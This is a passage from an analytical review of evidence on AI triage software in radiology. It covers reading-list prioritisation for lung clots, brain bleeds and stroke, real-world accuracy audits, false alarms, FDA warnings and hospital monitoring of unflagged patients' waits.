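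The two periods also differed in other ways. The second began around December 2019, so almost all of it fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of outpatients dropped from 11% to 7%, and the number of doctors reading the scans rose from 63 to 72. Thompson and colleagues did not adjust for these changes or test whether radiologists missed fewer clots.

### What the model's success depends on

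QuCAD's predictions fall within both confidence intervals, but they depend on a guess about staffing, because the hospital's timestamps don't show how many radiologists were available at any moment. Radiologists there said three or four were usually on site to read these scans, so Thompson and colleagues ran the model with two to five. The predictions in the table assume three, day and night.

The model predicts a saving of close to zero during working hours with four radiologists, and a saving of about an hour during off-hours with two. For a rota of four by day and two by night, it would therefore have predicted the opposite of what happened.

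The model also leaves much of the turnaround time unexplained. Its inputs imply that, without the software, a scan with a clot would take about 45 minutes in working hours and 15 minutes off-hours, including the reading, but the measured averages were 69 and 45 minutes. Phone calls, teaching and other interruptions may account for some of the 25 to 30 minute difference. The archive recorded when a radiologist closed a case but not when they opened it, so Thompson and colleagues estimated reading times from the gaps between the cases that residents closed, leaving out gaps of more than an hour.

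The study provides better evidence about the effect of staffing than about the model's accuracy. It suggests that small differences in staffing can determine whether a device saves time. Those differences alone could cause honestly conducted studies of the same software to produce different results.

### Conflicting results for lung clots

Thompson and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier studies had reached different conclusions. Schmuelling's team had studied an emergency department nine months after it installed pulmonary embolism software. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Rothenberg's team studied suspected clots and Savage's team studied incidental clots, which are found by chance. *Artificial Intelligence Reduces Turnaround Time For Interpretation of CT Angiograms* (Batra, Xi and Peshock, 2023) examined worklist reordering at a university hospital in Dallas while workloads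 were rising and staff were short. *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis* (Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2023) studied incidental clots at a cancer centre.

The table gives the turnaround time for scans with a clot. The figures are means, except for Topff's, which are medians.

| Study | Setting and design | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
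| Schmuelling | Emergency department, before and after | Short | −7 min, not significant |
| Thompson, off-hours | University hospital, before and after | 44.8 min | −2.8 min, not significant |
| Rothenberg | University hospital, prospective | 52.1 min | −8.1 min, not significant |
| Batra | University hospital, before and after | 59.9 min | −12.3 min |
| Thompson, working hours | University hospital, before and after | 68.9 min | −22.2 min |
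| Savage | University hospital, prospective, incidental clots | – | No significant change |
| Topff | Cancer centre with a backlog, incidental clots | 7,772 min | −7,624 min |

In Dallas, the whole gain came from the wait, which fell from 33.4 minutes to 21.4, while reading took as long as before. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that during regular hours, the wait became shorter for scans ordered as routine, but not for urgent or stat ones. According to the abstract reproduced by Aidoc, the team compared the same six months of the year, October to March, which removes seasonal differences. The second period ended just as the pandemic was beginning.

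Rothenberg's results are more mixed than they appear in the table. According to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, patients waited less, but turnaround times, radiologists' accuracy and the rate of missed clots did not improve. The team recommended integrating the software into the worklist in future research.

### Clots that nobody was looking for

The cancer centre had by far the largest gain and by far the longest waits. Its waits were long because 97% of the scans were of outpatients, mostly for follow-up after treatment, and the department had a backlog. Topff and colleagues compared three periods of 15 weeks. In the first, radiologists worked as usual. In the second, staff radiologists screened new scans for clots during working hours and immediately reported any they found. In the third, the software marked suspicious scans with a bright colour in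 the worklist.

The median time before a radiologist opened a scan with a clot was 7,714 minutes in the first period, 4,973 in the second and 87 in the third. The difference between the first two could have been due to chance, and Topff and colleagues suspect that screening by hand took too much time. The software analyzed scans in a median of three minutes, without taking any of the radiologists' time.

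Radiologists also missed a much smaller share of clots in the third period. In the first two periods, the radiologists or, later, the software found 105 clots, of which the radiologists had missed 47. In the third, they missed one of 38. No one reviewed scans that both the radiologist and the software had judged negative, so these figures exclude clots that both missed.

This affects how the times should be interpreted, because Topff and colleagues measured them up to the moment a radiologist opened the scan. A clot that the radiologist then overlooked still counts as found at that moment. For almost half of the clots in the earlier periods, the software's main benefit would have been getting them noticed at all. It is less certain whether these patients would have been better off, since the study did not follow their health. Of the 48 clots that radiologists missed across the study, 40 were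 in the smaller branches of the lung arteries, and treatment with blood thinners carries its own risks.

In Alabama, the software also helped radiologists find incidental clots but did not speed up their reports. Diagnostic Imaging reports a 16% increase in sensitivity and no significant change in specificity, based on 1,467 scans read without the software and 3,182 read with it. Accuracy did not improve for suspected clots at the same hospital. Radiologists looking for a clot need less help seeing it than those checking whether a tumour has grown.

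### Conflicting results for brain bleeds

Studies of intracranial haemorrhage (ICH) are harder to compare because hospitals used the flag in different ways and many researchers did not compare the same patients before and after. O'Neill and colleagues came closest to isolating the flag's effect. They studied the Dallas department that tried one algorithm first as a pop-up, then as a mark, and then to reorder the worklist. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, neither the pop-up nor the mark changed waiting times after adjustment for queue length, but reordering did. The table shows the resulting waits, taken from the abstract on Aidoc's website.

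Two other studies compared flagged scans with unflagged ones in a single period. One is the Geisinger study by Arbabshirani and colleagues. The other, Ginat's *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist Decreases Scan View* (2021), covered 8,723 head CTs and five radiologists. In Ginat's study, flagged scans moved up the list and triggered an alert.

Two more studies compared periods before and after hospitals introduced software that showed a pop-up but did not reorder the worklist. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022) covers Basel, and *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) covers Melbourne.

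| Study | Measure, in minutes | Flagged, or with a bleed | Unflagged, or without a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill, with reordering | Mean wait | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| Arbabshirani, routine scans | Median time to interpretation | 19 | 512 |
| Ginat, emergency | Mean time to opening | 72 | 85 |
| Ginat, inpatients | Mean time to opening | 352 | 390 |
| Ginat, outpatients | Mean time to opening | 70 | 674 |
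| Seyam, before → after | Time until the bleed was communicated; stay in the emergency department if there was no bleed | 70 → 63 | 175 → 164 |
| Zia, before → after | Mean turnaround | 66.7 → 80.0 | 90.9 → 133.2 |

Ginat's difference between flagged and other scans was statistically significant for outpatients and inpatients but not for emergency patients, whose scans radiologists already open quickly. The emergency medians were 14 minutes for flagged scans and 16 for the others. The inpatient median was 298 minutes in both groups, so the typical flagged inpatient gained no time.

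Comparing flagged with unflagged scans can't show that the flag caused the large difference among outpatients, because patients with a bleed are often visibly ill, and their doctors may phone the radiologist or mark the scan as urgent. Before the Melbourne hospital had any triage software, its outpatient scans with a bleed took an average of 69.7 minutes to report, compared with 421 for those without one. Only 12 outpatients had a bleed, so the figure is imprecise, but the gap resembles the one Ginat found. The same objection applies less strongly to the Geisinger figures, since the team counted only scans that doctors had ordered as routine.

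In Basel, none of the changes for patients with a bleed could be clearly distinguished from chance. The time to communicate a bleed fell most during working hours, from 96 minutes to 78, but the time until the emergency department called in another speciality barely changed, from 166 minutes to 163. Reports took 60 minutes before and 63 after, according to AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow*.

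Zia and colleagues found that reports of bleeds took significantly longer after the hospital introduced the software. The increase came from inpatients, whose average rose from 63.5 minutes to 86.1. The average for emergency patients with a bleed fell by 3.7 minutes, which could easily be due to chance. The software's pop-up ran on separate computers in the reading rooms, and many radiologists looked at it only after reading the scan. Nine of the 26 who answered a survey said they never used it. Emergency doctors at this hospital can also walk into a reporting room in their own department and tell the radiologist whose scan to read first, so the department already had an effective form of triage.

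The least favourable result is from Alabama, where Radiology Business reports that the average turnaround for head CTs with a bleed increased after the introduction of Aidoc's software, and radiologists became less accurate, across nearly 10,000 scans in 2021. The other ICH studies in the table did not measure whether radiologists' accuracy changed, but Zia and colleagues checked how much it could improve by running the software on 2,916 earlier head CTs. They found two small bleeds that the reports had missed and no later scan had followed up. Neither patient suffered lasting harm.

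### Does a long wait explain the gains?

Topff told RSNA that prioritisation matters most where reports take a long time. The PE studies fit this well. In the four results with a known average turnaround of 44 to 69 minutes before triage was introduced, the saving rose with that average, from 3 minutes to 8, 12 and 22. The cancer centre, where turnaround had been five days, saved almost all of that time.

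The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the change is calculated from the earlier turnaround. A hospital that had an unusually slow year before it installed the software would have a high baseline, and its times would probably improve the next year even without the software. Comparisons within a hospital are more convincing. In Dallas, both the PE and the ICH studies found the largest gains among scans ordered as routine, which normally wait longest. In Chicago, the gain appeared during the busier hours.

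But a long wait doesn't guarantee that an alert will help. In Melbourne and Basel, scans with a bleed took an hour or more to report, yet a pop-up produced no clear gain. O'Neill's three phases suggest that radiologists may not interrupt their work for an alert where the wait is short, so the software has to reorder the list itself. A coloured mark was enough at the cancer centre because scans stayed on the list for days, which gave radiologists many chances to notice the mark and pick the case.

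Ginat's inpatients are the clearest exception. Half of them waited about five hours or more, yet the flag made almost no difference. The software had flagged 41% of their scans, compared with 6% in the emergency department and 9% among outpatients. With so many flags, most flagged scans still wait behind other flagged scans. Many may also have shown a bleed that was already known. In Melbourne, most flagged scans came from inpatients and were often follow-up scans of known bleeds, and the radiologists there thought the software solved a problem they didn't have. Aidoc later added a "follow-up" label for patients who had already had a flag in the past week.

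So the gains seem to depend on how long scans wait, how few of them the software flags, and whether the flag changes what the radiologist opens next. The algorithm's accuracy can't explain much of the difference in results, because its sensitivity for bleeds was similar in Basel (87%), Melbourne (86%) and Ginat's study (88%).

### Alerts to treatment teams

For large vessel occlusion (LVO), the more useful measures are how soon a specialist is notified and how soon treatment starts. El Rai and colleagues cite results in which LVO alerts led to notification 22 minutes earlier and groin puncture for thrombectomy 23 minutes earlier. The reduction in time to treatment is about twice the 11 minutes found in the randomised Houston trial. The hospitals may have been slower to begin with, or the comparison may include the effects of other improvements in stroke care, which the Houston design could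 partly separate out.

An earlier puncture also doesn't show that patients recover better. As in Houston, the measure leaves out stroke patients who had no thrombectomy and all other patients with scans in the reading queue.

*Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* describes a hospital network where software alerts a specialist team when it detects a lung clot and signs of strain on the heart. Transfers to the team rose from 36 in the year before the software was introduced to 72 in the first year after and 75 in the second. Over the same years, procedures to remove the clot through a catheter rose from 10 to 18 and then 28.

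The share of transferred patients who had the procedures went from 28% to 25% and then 37%. The alert may therefore have brought more patients to the team without at first changing how the team treated them. It is unclear whether the extra patients benefited, because many people with a lung clot do well on blood thinners alone. The study covered only transferred patients, so it can't show what happened to patients whose scans produced no alert.

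### Deaths and hospital stays

*The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* (Kotovich, Twig and colleagues, 2023) compared 289 patients with a brain bleed at Sheba Medical Center in Israel in 2017 with 298 in 2019, after the hospital had installed Aidoc's software. It reported that deaths within 30 days fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, and that patients left hospital with slightly less disability. Deaths from ischaemic strokes and heart attacks, which the software did not analyse, showed no similar fall.

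The software seems unlikely to have prevented so many deaths, since CT turnaround time fell by only about an eighth, a change that was not statistically significant. Kotovich and colleagues suggest that flags also made radiologists more alert to subtle bleeds, and that patients on blood thinners benefited from earlier treatment. Deaths fell most in that group. But the share of patients recorded as taking such drugs dropped from 42% to 29%, and it fell similarly among the stroke and heart attack patients. This suggests that prescribing or record-keeping had changed.

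The way Kotovich and colleagues calculated death rates is a bigger problem. For the 30-day rates, they excluded patients who died more than 30 days after admission, but those patients were alive on day 30 and should count as survivors. This removed 61 patients from the earlier group and only 23 from the later one, presumably because the earlier patients had had more time to die. Counting them as survivors gives a 30-day death rate of 21.8% in the earlier group and 16.1% in the later one, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p is about 0.08).

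In Basel, mortality was 16.4% before the software and 16.8% after. Seyam and colleagues had not expected an improvement, because doctors still lack a specific treatment for most bleeds.

In studies of hospital stays, the improvement can be too large for the software to explain. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites a study by Davis and colleagues in which head CT reports came 8 minutes sooner and stays were 46 minutes shorter. In Basel, patients without a bleed left the emergency department 38 minutes sooner during working hours, although the software didn't reorder the worklist. Staff might have treated the absence of an alert as reassurance. But the comparison year ran from November 2019 to October 2020, and the pandemic changed how emergency departments worked.

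In *Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE*, Petry, Lansky and colleagues (2022) found that patients with a brain bleed or a lung clot had shorter stays after Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles adopted triage software. The comparison groups were other patients who had the same scans, patients with hip fractures, and everyone treated at the hospital. Patients with hip fractures are a sensible comparison because hospital-wide changes in discharge speed should affect their stays too, while a flag on a head CT should not. At Sheba, length of stay for patients with brain bleeds did not change significantly.

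### The other patients in the queue

Very few of these studies show whether unflagged patients waited longer. Thompson and colleagues had turnaround times for more than 9,500 chest scans without a confirmed clot, but published results only for scans with one. Batra's comparison and the turnaround results from Schmuelling, Rothenberg and Savage also covered only scans with a clot. Topff and colleagues plotted waiting times for negative scans, but used them to judge how much sooner radiologists opened positive ones and did not test whether waits for negative scans had increased.

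O'Neill's team reported a wait of 15.5 minutes for unflagged head CTs after reordering had begun, which doesn't show how much of that wait the reordering caused. Ginat's results for unflagged scans have the same limitation, since there is no earlier period to compare them with. Two imaging specialists from Wisconsin also noted, according to Health Imaging, that O'Neill's study included only head CTs without contrast, while many reading lists mix different examinations.

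Of these studies, only the Melbourne one reports before-and-after times for scans without a bleed. Their average turnaround rose by 42 minutes. This doesn't prove that triage harms other patients, because the software there didn't reorder the worklist and few radiologists relied on it. About four-fifths of the increase came from outpatients, who made up only 84 of the 1,234 negative scans in the later period. Their average turnaround rose from 7 hours to almost 17, and times varied enormously between patients.

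Only the cancer centre measured how long radiologists took to open scans with clots that the software had missed. They took between 21 hours and almost nine days for the four missed scans, compared with a median of about an hour for the 34 scans with clots that it flagged. But radiologists had typically taken more than five days to open scans with clots before the software was introduced, so there is no sign that these four patients waited longer than they would have without it. The software did not analyse another 315 scans, 7% of the total, and two of them showed a clot.

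The expected delays to other scans are so small that most of these studies would have been unlikely to detect them. In Chicago, the software would flag about one in 200 of all examinations. If each flagged examination is read half an hour sooner, the average delay to each of the others is well under a minute. At the cancer centre, moving about 1% of scans forward by five days would delay each of the others by roughly an hour and a half, on top of a wait of several days. Those are averages for one device that looks for one uncommon finding. In Ginat's study, the software flagged 21% of the head CTs it analysed, and a hospital that adds more devices will flag more of its list. None of the hospital studies followed patients on a reordered list who had a different emergency from the one the software looked for, such as a ruptured aorta.

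### What else changed

The rise in Melbourne, between two periods only four months apart, also shows how much turnaround times can change for reasons unrelated to the software. If outpatient reporting times had fallen by as much as they rose, the hospital might have published the result as a success for the software.

Researchers can guard against this by checking whether times improved more for scans with a bleed than for scans without one, since a staff shortage or a new rota should affect both. In Melbourne's emergency department, the average time fell by 4 minutes for bleeds and rose by 10 for other scans, so the software looks somewhat better than the 4-minute drop alone suggests. This check works less well when the software reorders the worklist, because any delay to the unflagged scans inflates the apparent gain, as in the Rochester trial. A comparison group outside the queue, like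 the hip fractures in Los Angeles, avoids the problem.

Hospitals also tend to change several things at once. Ridley, in *SIIM*, describes a project at UT Southwestern in Dallas for outpatients with an incidental lung clot. The hospital introduced triage software and, in the same new workflow, gave CT technologists a role in responding to its results. Patients reached the emergency department or received blood thinners significantly sooner. Having a technologist who can stop a patient from going home may well matter more than moving the scan up the reading queue, but the project can't separate the two effects. People can also work faster because they know someone is timing them. Topff and colleagues avoided this by recording the times without telling the radiologists.

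Commercial ties are common in these studies but don't consistently predict the results. Sheba had been an early test site for Aidoc since 2016, according to AuntMinnie's *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives*. Aidoc lent its software to the Melbourne hospital for the trial period, and the result was unfavourable. Aidoc also supplied the software to the cancer centre, where the researchers controlled the data and reported no funding for the work. The company had no part in the Chicago study, although some of the FDA researchers involved were testing a model they had built themselves.

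A company's influence is easier to see in the design of *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* (Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues, 2024), a study of software that flags suspected aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Several of the researchers, including Cotena, worked for the manufacturer, Avicenna.AI. Three radiologists each read 95 saved scans in random order. A month later, they read the same scans with the software's flags and with suspicious scans first. The average time to diagnose a dissection fell from 15.8 minutes to 5.1.

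As in the Singapore study, all the scans were available at the start. More than a third showed a dissection, and the radiologists had nothing else to read. They also read faster the second time, taking 14 seconds per scan instead of 21, so they reached even the unflagged scans about a minute sooner on average, which reordering alone could not have achieved.

Publication bias is harder to assess. Schmuelling, Zia and both Alabama teams published disappointing results, so journals accept at least some such studies. Hospitals that never measure the devices' effects may leave a larger gap in the evidence. Thompson and colleagues point out that large academic centres are best placed to conduct and publish these studies, and that they often have more radiologists and other ways of finding urgent cases. Results from these centres may therefore not hold for small, short-staffed hospitals, where the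 queueing models predict the largest effects.

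## Missed cases, false alarms and monitoring once devices are in use

A triage device can save time only for patients whose scans it flags correctly. Manufacturers measure accuracy before clearance, on selected sets that often have a far higher proportion of scans showing disease than a hospital sees. Once a device is in use, researchers usually audit it by comparing its result for each scan with the radiologist's report.

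### Blocked arteries outside the tested vessels

Kunst and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence*, audited two stroke-alert devices, each at a different US hospital. The FDA funded the study and some FDA researchers took part, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023). The team used consecutive CT angiograms from patients with suspected strokes and sorted the blockages by artery. Sriwastwa, Aziz and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*, did much the same for 3,576 patients at a stroke centre that used Viz.ai's software (hospital C in the table).

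The internal carotid artery carries blood up the neck into the brain, where the middle cerebral artery continues from it. M1 is the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery, and M2 is the set of branches beyond its fork. The vertebral and basilar arteries supply the back of the brain.

| Sensitivity, by arteries counted | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% | 91% |
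| Internal carotid, M1 and M2 | 68.5% | 76.4% | 74% |
| Internal carotid, M1, vertebral and basilar | – | – | 73% |
| Internal carotid, M1 and medium-sized arteries | – | – | 65% |
| All large arteries near their origin | 59.9% | 59.4% | – |

In the internal carotid and M1, the software at hospital B did slightly better than its manufacturer's figure of 87.8%, which is also ContaCT's premarket result. The software at hospital A fell well short of the 97% its manufacturer reported. The ACR described both products as performing about as advertised in these arteries, which overstates the performance of the one at hospital A.

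The drop to about 60% has a different cause. Many patients had blockages in arteries that the software handles poorly or was never meant to check. Even if it had missed every blockage outside the internal carotid and M1, those would have had to make up about 30% of the total at hospital A and 35% at hospital B to lower overall sensitivity that far. It presumably flagged some, so the true shares were higher. Doctors increasingly treat some of these blockages by thrombectomy too.

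Other studies found the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a 2026 review, cites an evaluation at several centres in which sensitivity was 69.2% for M2 blockages and more than 87.3% for M1 blockages. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, a meta-analysis, included only one study of arteries at the back of the brain, by Mellander and colleagues. The software in that study detected none of the blockages in those arteries. The confidence interval for sensitivity reaches 20% because there were few cases, but a stroke team shouldn't rely on the software to flag these blockages.

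Some scans produced no result at all, and so no alert: 79 of 704 at hospital A and 20 of 642 at hospital B.

These audits treat the radiologist's report as the truth. If the software correctly flags a blockage that the radiologist overlooked, the audit counts a false alarm, and if both overlook it, the audit counts a correct negative. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) addressed the first problem in a study of 3,031 CT angiograms from a ten-hospital region. Experts who did not know the earlier results reread every scan that either the software or the report had marked as positive or doubtful. Blockages that both had missed would still go undetected.

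### Lung clots and brain bleeds

The largest recent audit of software that detects lung clots covers 30,678 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at 17 facilities of one US health system. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, found that Aidoc's product had a sensitivity of 86.8%, compared with 94.9% in its FDA submission. Its specificity was 99.1%, higher than at clearance.

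Sensitivity depended on where the clot was. The software flagged 99.3% of saddle emboli (clots that straddle the fork of the main lung artery), 91.2% of other clots in the large arteries, 82.3% in the next branches and 72.9% in the smallest. It flagged 95.2% of clots that were straining the heart. This is fairly reassuring for a triage device, because the clots it misses are mostly the less urgent ones. The stroke alerts are less reassuring because they miss some blocked basilar arteries, which are among the most dangerous strokes.

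The real figures are probably somewhat worse. Mansuri and colleagues excluded 24% of the original 40,490 scans because the report described the image quality as inadequate or left the diagnosis uncertain, although those patients were in the queue too.

Aidoc's separate product for incidental clots flagged 336 of 457, or 73.5%, compared with 89.7% at clearance.

Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, studied Avicenna.AI's software for detecting intracranial haemorrhage in a service that reads scans remotely for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The software flagged 1,192 of 1,576 bleeds (75.6%). *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) compared another product with residents on 2,153 emergency CTs. That product caught 84.0% of the bleeds, while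 the residents caught 96.4% and raised far fewer false alarms. A hospital where a resident promptly looks at every head CT may therefore already have better triage than the software provides.

### How many flags are right

Mastrianni and colleagues averaged the published accuracy of 12 cleared devices for large vessel occlusion (LVO) and got a sensitivity of 92.4% and a specificity of 91.4%. In the stroke data they used, 12.5% of CT angiograms showed an LVO. Out of 1,000 such scans:

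| | LVO | No LVO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 115 | 75 | 190 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 800 | 810 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the device's 190 flags, 115 are correct, a positive predictive value of 61%. Suppose the hospital also sends the software angiograms of patients with headaches or dizziness, and only 2% of the scans show a large vessel occlusion (LVO). In 1,000 scans, the device flags 18 of the 20 LVOs and raises 84 false alarms, so 18% of its flags are correct.

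The estimate of ten misses is also optimistic. If the 125 patients had blockages in the same mix of arteries as at hospital B, where overall sensitivity was 59.4%, the software would miss 51 patients.

The audits show how much these shares vary in practice. The prevalence in the second row and the share of correct flags in the last row were calculated from the published figures.

| Software and setting | Scans with the disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were right |
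|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleeds, Veterans Affairs | 2.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 21% |
| Brain bleeds, emergency CTs read by residents | about 15% | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73% |
| Suspected lung clots, 17 facilities | 10.7% | 86.8% | 99.1% | 92% |
| Incidental lung clots, 17 facilities | 1.2% | 73.5% | 99.8% | about 82% |

Most flags can be correct even when a disease is rare. Incidental lung clots were rarer than the veterans' brain bleeds, yet about four in five clot flags were correct, because the software wrongly flagged only two in every thousand scans without a clot. The bleed software wrongly flagged 79 in every thousand scans without a bleed.

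Low prevalence also makes unflagged scans look safer than they are. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that fewer than 2% of unflagged scans in a typical emergency department show a bleed, and cites this as support for "confident deprioritization". In the Veterans Affairs data, only 0.7% of unflagged scans showed a bleed, but those scans included a quarter of all the bleeds. A device that never flagged anything would have left bleeds in just 2.7% of its unflagged scans. The relevant measure for a patient with a bleed is sensitivity, the share of bleeds that the device flags.

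### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

The best measurements come from the Veterans Affairs service, where radiologists saw the software's result while reading. Scans without a bleed took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read if the software had wrongly flagged them, and 8 minutes 38 seconds if it hadn't. Over the 14-month study, the extra minute for each of 4,464 false alarms adds up to about 77 hours.

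Some of that minute may have nothing to do with the flag, because calcium deposits and motion artefacts cause false alarms and also make a scan slower to read. A fairer comparison would use scans read before the software was installed that it would have flagged. If the flags did cause the delay, they increased the total reading work by roughly 1%. Reordering alone leaves the average wait unchanged, but extra reading work lengthens it. In the one-radiologist model with 10-minute readings, 1% more work adds over two minutes to the average wait at a traffic intensity of 0.8, and about three-quarters of an hour at 0.95.

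Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in the same service. Only 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 20 agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Two trusted the software when it contradicted their first impression. 21 agreed that it identified most bleeds, although it had flagged three-quarters of bleeds in the earlier study.

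In *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (2025), Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues use what they call the accuracy paradox to explain why radiologists at their hospital disliked an alert for large vessel occlusion (LVO). Radiologists judge a device by the alerts they see, and when the disease is rare, most of those alerts are wrong, even if the device is accurate by the usual measures.

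"Alert fatigue" usually means that false alarms make clinicians slower to respond to true ones, and this effect is less certain. The neurovascular review asserts it, and research on other clinical alert systems makes it plausible. In Melbourne, some radiologists never used the pop-up, though they had other reasons as well. But neither the reading times nor the survey answers measure how quickly anyone responds to an alert. A hospital could use its own records to check whether radiologists take longer to open a scan after a correct flag as they see more false alarms. For a triage device, such a delay would matter more than the extra minute of reading, because a flag saves no time if nobody acts on it.

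### The FDA's letter on stroke alerts

On 11 April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers that information from real-world use suggested they might not know what LVO devices were for (*Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, 2022). The letter described no individual cases and gave no number of injuries.

According to the ACR, stroke doctors commonly get the result on a phone app supplied by the software's manufacturer, with little or no warning that it is for triage only. They may then act on it before a radiologist has checked the scan, especially when no expert is available to read it at once. In effect, the software has become a diagnostic tool, a use the FDA had not cleared.

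The FDA warned that such misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It told doctors never to substitute an alert for a radiologist's interpretation, and to find out which arteries their product was designed and tested to check. It also stressed that the device cannot rule out an LVO, so an unflagged scan may still show one. Unflagged scans stay in the queue, and a radiologist still reads them "according to the standard of care".

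In October 2022 the FDA cleared a revised label for Viz.ai's stroke alert, by then renamed Viz LVO. The clearance document, reproduced by Innolitics (2022), specifies that the software analyses the end of the internal carotid artery and M1, which the original indications had not named. Doctors could now find on the label the information the FDA had told them to look for. Viz.ai submitted no new clinical data because only the wording had changed.

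The FDA updated the letter on 26 July 2023 to add the study by Kunst and colleagues, but did not change its recommendations. The study supports the warning because about four in ten blockages across all large arteries went unflagged at each hospital.

In the letter, the FDA presents delay as a consequence of misuse, such as relying on the device for a diagnosis. That explanation omits delays caused by reordering the worklist, which can make unflagged patients wait longer even when everyone uses the device as intended.

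### Why delays seldom become adverse event reports

US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Doctors can report problems voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's safety reporting programme.

A missed stroke can be reported to the FDA this way because a doctor can see the blockage on the scan and notice that no alert arrived. A delayed reading is much less likely to be reported. Suppose a CT showing a torn aorta waits an extra 40 minutes while radiologists read flagged head scans. The software has worked as designed. The radiologist who opens the CT usually can't see how many cases overtook it, and the patient's doctor knows only that the radiology report was slow, as it often is on a busy night. If the hospital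 has no software for torn aortas, the device never analysed this patient's scan, so hardly anyone would think to name it in a report to the FDA.

Adverse event reports also don't include the number of patients exposed to the device, so the FDA couldn't calculate how often delays happen even if a few were reported. An absence of reports is poor evidence that unflagged patients are safe.

### Local audits, registries and drift

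That leaves much of the monitoring to hospitals. According to Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, not all vendors track how their software performs at each site, and those that do track it incompletely. Checking thousands of reports by hand takes too long, so the researchers used nine language models to classify 29,766 head CT reports from 14 hospitals by whether their conclusions described a bleed. They then compared these classifications with the results of Viz.ai's ICH software.

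The method had some trouble even with a yes-or-no question. The language models often mistook bleeding under the scalp for bleeding inside the skull. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 reports, mostly ones where the models and the software disagreed, and found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in this study, such as GPT-4o, but no model can identify a finding from a report that reads "no change". The radiologists who wrote the reports had already seen the software's results, so the reports were not an independent check. The system also didn't record how many scans the software had failed to process.

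An audit also has to be repeated, because accuracy can drift. Many cleared algorithms, including Viz LVO's, are locked, so they don't learn from new scans. But the scans can change when a hospital buys a scanner, adopts a new protocol or alters its image processing, and the mix of patients can change too. Flanders and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of AI models can deteriorate over time, though it comes from a study of models in many fields and isn't a rate for triage devices. The vendor may also update the software. Mansuri and colleagues couldn't establish whether their hospitals had used the version that Aidoc tested for its FDA submission, so a different version could explain part of the gap in sensitivity.

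A rise in false alarms is much easier to notice than a rise in missed cases. At a hospital that does 10,000 head CTs a year, of which 2.7% show a bleed, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 8% to 12% after a scanner change would stand out within a month, because the hospital does over 800 scans in that time. A fall in sensitivity from 88% to 78% would take longer to detect, because only about 22 scans a month show a bleed. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the hospital would need around 220 bleeds from before the change and 220 from after it, or nearly ten months of scans on each side.

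Pooling data would shorten that time. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry lets hospitals see how often their software agrees with radiologists' reports and compare that rate with other sites. If sensitivity fell at the same time at several hospitals with the same scanner, the registry could reveal it long before any one hospital could. Checking each case as it comes in is faster. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a Stanford system in which a group of other models analyses the same scan, and disagreement among them suggests that the commercial result is less reliable. In a policy brief on that work, Cheuy, Na and colleagues write that hospitals use many radiology AI tools with little monitoring, which leaves clinicians to work out which results to trust.

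### Measuring the wait of an unflagged patient

These methods all compare the software's answer with the correct one without measuring how long a scan waited, so a device could pass every audit while delaying other emergencies.

To find such delays, a hospital needs timestamps for every examination on the shared worklist, including those the software never analyses. These should show when the examination joined the list, when it was flagged, if it was, and when a radiologist first opened it. The hospital also needs to know which unflagged patients had an urgent condition of any kind. The language models that search reports for bleeds could also search for torn aortas and perforated bowels. The hospital can then separate the emergencies the software missed, those it wasn't designed to find, and those on scans it never processed, and count how many in each group waited longer than, say, an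 hour.

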